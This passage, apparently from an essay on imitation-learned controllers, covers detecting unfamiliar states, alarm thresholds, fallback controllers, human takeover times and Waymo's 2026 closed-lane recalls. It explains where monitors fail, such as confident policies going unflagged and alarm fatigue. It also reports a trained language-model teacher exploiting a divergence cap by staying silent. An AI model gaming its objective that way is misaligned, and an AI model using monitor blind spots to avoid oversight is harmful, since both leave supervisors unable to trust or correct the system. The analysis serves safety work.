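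A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the original teacher above the trained one in 84.7% of comparisons with the cap at 10 and 88.7% with the cap at 20. Making the conversations longer under the same cap did not reduce the proportion of the trained teacher's responses that were silent. An air traffic system whose clone receives its own recent actions as inputs could have a similar weakness.

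The theory is about an imitator with unlimited computing power and a controller clever enough to exploit that imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment confirms only parts of the argument. In particular, silence was a simple strategy, but its simplicity did not come from its being the best one. Practical clones can also be overconfident and so may rule out too much. The objection is weaker for a controller that chooses from a short list of actions behind a safety filter, because hard constraints exclude known dangers whatever probability the clone gives them. It still applies fully to harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid.

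Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, a change they summarize as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator keeps every explanation of the operators' behaviour that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give a late turn probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the turn gets 0. When the true explanation is among those kept, no action gets a higher probability than the operators would give it, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the operators themselves.

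The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. In theory these requests become rare over time. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. It could be approximated by training several clones and comparing them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the clones may overlook the same possibility.

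## Detecting unfamiliar states and handing control back

Nobody can yet compute Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator efficiently, so working controllers need a way to detect, with less computation, states that neither their data nor their rules cover. Suppose volcanic ash closes half of a sector and a dozen aircraft turn back at once. The log contains no day like this, and the 5-mile rule excludes some instructions but doesn't help the controller choose among the rest. The controller has to detect that the state is unfamiliar early enough for a person or another system to take over if necessary.

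### Why a policy can be confident without data

A policy already computes a probability for its chosen action, but that probability is a poor guide to whether the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a clone chooses between climbing aircraft A and turning aircraft B, and it scores the climb above the turn by 0.04 for every knot by which A is faster than B. In the log, A was never more than 50 knots faster. At that difference the gap between the scores is 2, so the softmax gives the climb a probability of 0.88, which may match the operators well. If A is a military jet flying 300 knots faster than B, the gap is 12 and the probability rises to 0.999994, even though no operator in the log ever handled such a case.

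Training adjusts the network's scores only where there are records, and further out the network extends whatever trend it has learned. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that for ReLU networks, a very common kind, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes their confidence towards 1.

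Low confidence is ambiguous too, because a well-trained clone will also be unsure in a familiar state where operators often disagreed.

### Signals that a state is unfamiliar

One alternative is to train several copies of the policy from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. The copies agree where records are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same records, but they can differ elsewhere. ThriftyDAgger uses this disagreement to decide when to ask a person for help. Measuring disagreement would miss the military jet, though. If five copies had learned gaps between 0.03 and 0.05 per knot, each would give the climb a probability above 0.999, so they would agree almost perfectly.

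Measuring the distance from the new state to the nearest recorded one would immediately flag the jet as unfamiliar, since its speed is 250 knots outside the recorded range. But the designer has to decide how many knots count as much as 1,000 feet of altitude, and a large difference in an irrelevant variable can set off the alarm. Distances between camera images are particularly hard to interpret.

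A related method estimates the support of the training data, the set of states that the operators had some chance of visiting. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) treats everything inside the support as safe, because a careful demonstrator went there, and everything outside it as possibly unsafe. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the recorded states and leaves out a small share as outliers, about 5% in the paper's simulated test.

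That share is a problem for rare events. If operators acted late in only 0.2% of recorded conflicts, those conflicts could all fall outside the boundary, and the controller would treat the few emergencies it has examples of as unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which a robot passes through some region only at the start of a task, so the region makes up a tiny fraction of a long recording. They fit a separate boundary for each time step. This works well if every run follows the same timetable, as a robot's pushing task may, but traffic in an air sector has no such timetable.

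Recent monitors often use a trained network to detect unfamiliar states. In random network distillation, the developer keeps one network's random weights fixed and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on the demonstrations. Like a controller trained to imitate operators, the second network tends to be accurate near its training data and poor elsewhere, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity.

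### Setting the alarm

All of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction can set that threshold without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

Suppose a developer has 199 scores from familiar states and will accept an alarm in 5% of familiar states. The threshold is the score whose place in the ranking, counting from the smallest, is

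(199 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 190

so the alarm sounds when a new score is higher than the 190th smallest of the old ones. If the new state is also familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top ten, and 10/200 is 5%. A stricter target needs more data. For false alarms in 0.1% of familiar states, the developer needs at least 999 scores.

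The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 199 scores the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 8%.

This calculation limits false alarms, but it uses no data from dangerous states, so it can't show how many of them the alarm will catch. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the 5% target exactly but catch only 5% of dangerous states. Some dangerous states also get normal scores, such as those that follow an unrecorded change in the handover level between two sectors.

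The calculation also assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Scores from successive states in one run are not, because a storm that raises one score will probably raise the next fifty. The 199 scores from a single afternoon may therefore contain little more information than a handful of independent ones. Even with a correct threshold, a controller that checks its state every six seconds would raise an average of 30 false alarms an hour, mostly in bursts.

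It is better to set the threshold using whole runs. If the developer takes the highest score from each of 199 separate runs and uses the 190th smallest as the threshold, only 5% of familiar runs will contain a false alarm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies a refined version to robots, with a threshold that varies during the task. It calibrates the threshold on successful runs by the trained policy. A threshold set on the operators' records would give too many alarms, because the controller reaches states that the operators did not. The guarantee covers only successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs, so a new camera position or a new generator on the grid can invalidate it.

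### How well current monitors work

Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure. They tested it on four simulated robot-arm tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised a camera by 10 centimetres during the run, started with the towel crumpled beside a blue spatula, or gave the robot a green cleaning towel after training it only with white and grey ones.

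Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The best scoring method in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers who had to choose one scoring method in advance would do somewhat worse. The real-robot figures are also based on only 50 test runs, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

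A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 76% might catch 57% of failures and raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If the controller it monitored failed once in 1,000 runs, only about one alarm in 90 would be genuine, and supervisors would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

In some unfamiliar settings on the real robot, most methods flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues argue that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a developer can do that only after the controller has worked there. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) addresses the same weakness with a method that raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually varied. The method should ignore a harmless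 change, such as a new towel colour, but it would also raise no alarm when a policy is confident in a dangerous new state, as the policy faced with the military jet was.

The warnings also come late. On average, the fastest methods in FAIL-Detect raised an alarm before a successful run would have finished, which is useful for a robot that would otherwise keep trying. But the illustrated alarms came when a part slipped out of the gripper or both arms dropped a hammer, so the monitor was detecting a failure that had already happened. An alarm that came only when two aircraft lost separation would have almost no value. An older method, STAC, compares successive batches of 256 predicted action sequences and looks for abrupt changes of plan. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for the best new score, and nearly always raised its alarm after a successful run would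 have ended.

### Stopping, falling back and recovering

A controller can detect a hazard and still respond badly to it. In May 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, recalled cars over flooded roads. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator NHTSA, a car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and "slow but not stop", so it could still drive into the water.

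Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm bolted to a table, but an aircraft can't stop. The nearest equivalent is to circle, and the air traffic controller has to find each aircraft a free level for that. If the autonomous controller stops issuing instructions, aircraft on converging paths stay on them. On a power grid, generation has to match demand at every moment, and an overloaded line stays overloaded until someone acts or it disconnects itself, which may overload neighbouring lines. In de Jong and colleagues' simulation, doing nothing got the grid through fewer than half of the days with random outages.

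Stopping is safer if the controller prepares for it. Agent Mallard, unlike Hawk and Falcon, accepts a plan only if aircraft would stay apart for 15 minutes after a radio failure. A controller that met this standard with every instruction could stop giving instructions in an unfamiliar state, and its supervisor would have up to 15 minutes to take over, as long as the aircraft behaved as predicted.

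#### A simpler controller in reserve

Another response is to switch to a controller simple enough to verify. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes a system in which a complex controller runs the plant as long as the state stays within the region from which the simple one can recover. The cooling plants run by Luo and colleagues' controller worked similarly, with the old rule-based program as the backup.

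The switch has to come early enough for the reserve program to work. In the crossing example, suppose the reserve program can turn an aircraft left by at most 15 degrees. If it takes over when A is 15 miles from the crossing point, it needs a turn of about 14 degrees and succeeds. At 7.5 miles it would need 27 degrees and fail, so an unfamiliarity alarm that came a minute late would make the reserve program useless.

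A controller can also hand over control when a direct measure of danger crosses a limit, even if the state is familiar. De Jong and colleagues' grid controller handed over to the N-1 program whenever a line was overloaded, which more than halved its failures under unfamiliar outages. Line load is easy to measure and directly related to the danger. Where such a quantity exists, it is probably a better trigger than a novelty score, though it may give less warning. A supervisor who knows the N-1 program's rules can also predict its actions, perhaps better than those of the learned controller.

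#### Steering back towards the demonstrations

The controller can also try to return to states it has data for instead of handing over control. In an early method for robots, Lee and colleagues estimate the region that the training data cover and give each state a score, which is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. When the score is too low for the size of the policy's proposed movement, the robot makes a tiny random movement and checks whether the score has risen. If the score has fallen, the robot reverses direction. It then takes a slightly larger step in the better direction and repeats the process until the learned policy can safely resume.

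The method comes with a proof that the robot stays safe. Suppose a command of size 1 can lower the score by at most 3. If the score is 0.6, any command smaller than 0.2 leaves it above zero, so the robot stays inside the boundary. As the robot nears the boundary, the permitted movements shrink towards zero and the robot stops. The proof assumes that the estimated boundary contains no unsafe states, and whether this is true depends on the data.

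In a simulated pushing task, this reduced collisions by 83% compared with the plain clone, averaged over training sets of different sizes, but the robot completed only 65% as many runs. Simply halting near the boundary also prevented collisions, but the robot completed fewer runs that way than with recovery. In another task, a da Vinci surgical robot had to follow a line drawn on gauze while a moving platform shook the gauze. The demonstrators had worked without shaking, so the clone had no examples of correcting for it.

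| | Completed | Halted | Strayed more than 4 mm from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Clone with recovery | 52% | 36% | 12% |

So the controller gained some ability to recover without new demonstrations. But the method assumes that the system comes to rest after every step, so that the robot can test a direction and undo the move. An airliner keeps moving, covering about 1.5 nautical miles in the 12 seconds a pilot might take to respond to a test instruction, and air traffic controllers would not accept small random turns. A planner with a model of the traffic could search for a way back to familiar states without testing it on real aircraft, if the model is still accurate in the unfamiliar state.

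Returning to familiar states may also be wrong. If a storm has closed the usual routes, the most familiar part of the airspace is also the most dangerous.

### How long a supervisor needs

As a last resort, the controller calls the supervisor. Most measurements of how long people take to respond come from drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when holding a device or looking at something else.

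Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control when nothing was urgent. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been reading. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A designer who allows only enough time for the average driver will leave the slowest drivers far too little.

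These figures measure when people took control, and people can grab the wheel before they understand the situation. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people video clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Longer clips helped them place the other cars more accurately up to a length of between 7 and 12 seconds, while their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

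An air traffic supervisor has more to take in than a driver, including flight levels, destinations and agreements with other sectors. The traffic also keeps moving, so a supervisor who spends a minute working out what is going on will face a harder problem than the one that set off the alarm.

### Skill that automation wears away

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then spends most of the time watching, but Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. When something does go wrong, the operator has to do the hardest part of the job with little recent practice. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30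 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

The better a controller copies operators' routine decisions, the more of that work it takes over, and the less operators practise the skill it was trained on. Later supervisors may never have done the job by hand. They would then have no experience of their own to help them predict what an operator would do, which would make the third premise of the argument from imitation much weaker.

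Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Supervising an autonomous controller relies far more on these mental skills than on manual control.

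Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. She also noted that simulators cannot include faults that nobody has thought of. Regular manual work also produces new demonstrations for training a cloned controller. It would also give operators practice with the plant as it is now, which may have changed since the original log was recorded.

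#### One supervisor for many systems

Automation saves labour only if a supervisor can look after more than one system. Suppose one person supervises 20, each needing six minutes of help once every ten hours on average. The supervisor is then busy only about a fifth of the time, but nearly one request in five arrives while another is still being handled. The resulting delay is acceptable for a driverless car that has stopped in a quiet street, but not for two converging aircraft.

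That estimate assumes that the calls are unrelated. Systems that share software and surroundings tend to encounter the same unfamiliar state at the same time. If seven of the 20 called at once, the last would wait 36 minutes. Systems that rarely need help can therefore need more supervisors than their average workload suggests.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had this kind of trouble in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways in one incident on April 11 and five on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway driving on June 25. The changes included better recognition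 of construction zones, lower speeds near them and more help from remote staff.

The problem came back in the autumn. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, Waymo released an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more of its cars entered coned-off lanes. The next day, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic.

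California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Nobody reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

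Eleven incidents in 40 days is a low rate for a fleet of this size. If every car had been in service every day, each would have averaged one incident about every 45 years, so a single driver's log, however long, might contain no comparable scene. A large fleet still encounters such scenes every week, and often several cars encounter the same one.

The published accounts do not support attributing the incidents to a clone that had too few demonstrations of roadworks. According to the July report to NHTSA, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank, and the report doesn't mention imitation or training data. The November filing, as Wilkins quotes it, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo's researchers have published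 work on imitation, but none of these documents connects it with the incidents.

The two faults named in July would call for different remedies. If a car fails to recognize a construction zone, a novelty alarm might still detect that the scene is unusual. If the car recognizes the zone and enters anyway because it gives more weight to avoiding another hazard, the alarm helps little, and the designer has to change the car's priorities or make the closure a hard constraint. Waymo has not published whether its cars treated these scenes as unfamiliar.

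For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This avoids sudden handovers because the decision comes before the trip rather than at full speed beside traffic cones. A grid company could likewise return control to its operators before planned maintenance puts the grid into an arrangement that the controller has no data for. This approach works only for situations that someone can identify in advance.

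California's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. If incidents were independent, a fleet that still had them at the autumn rate would have about a 5% chance of going 11 days without one. But incidents come in clusters, so two weeks without incidents would be much weaker evidence than that figure suggests. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo will have to gather much of its evidence in simulation or in other states.
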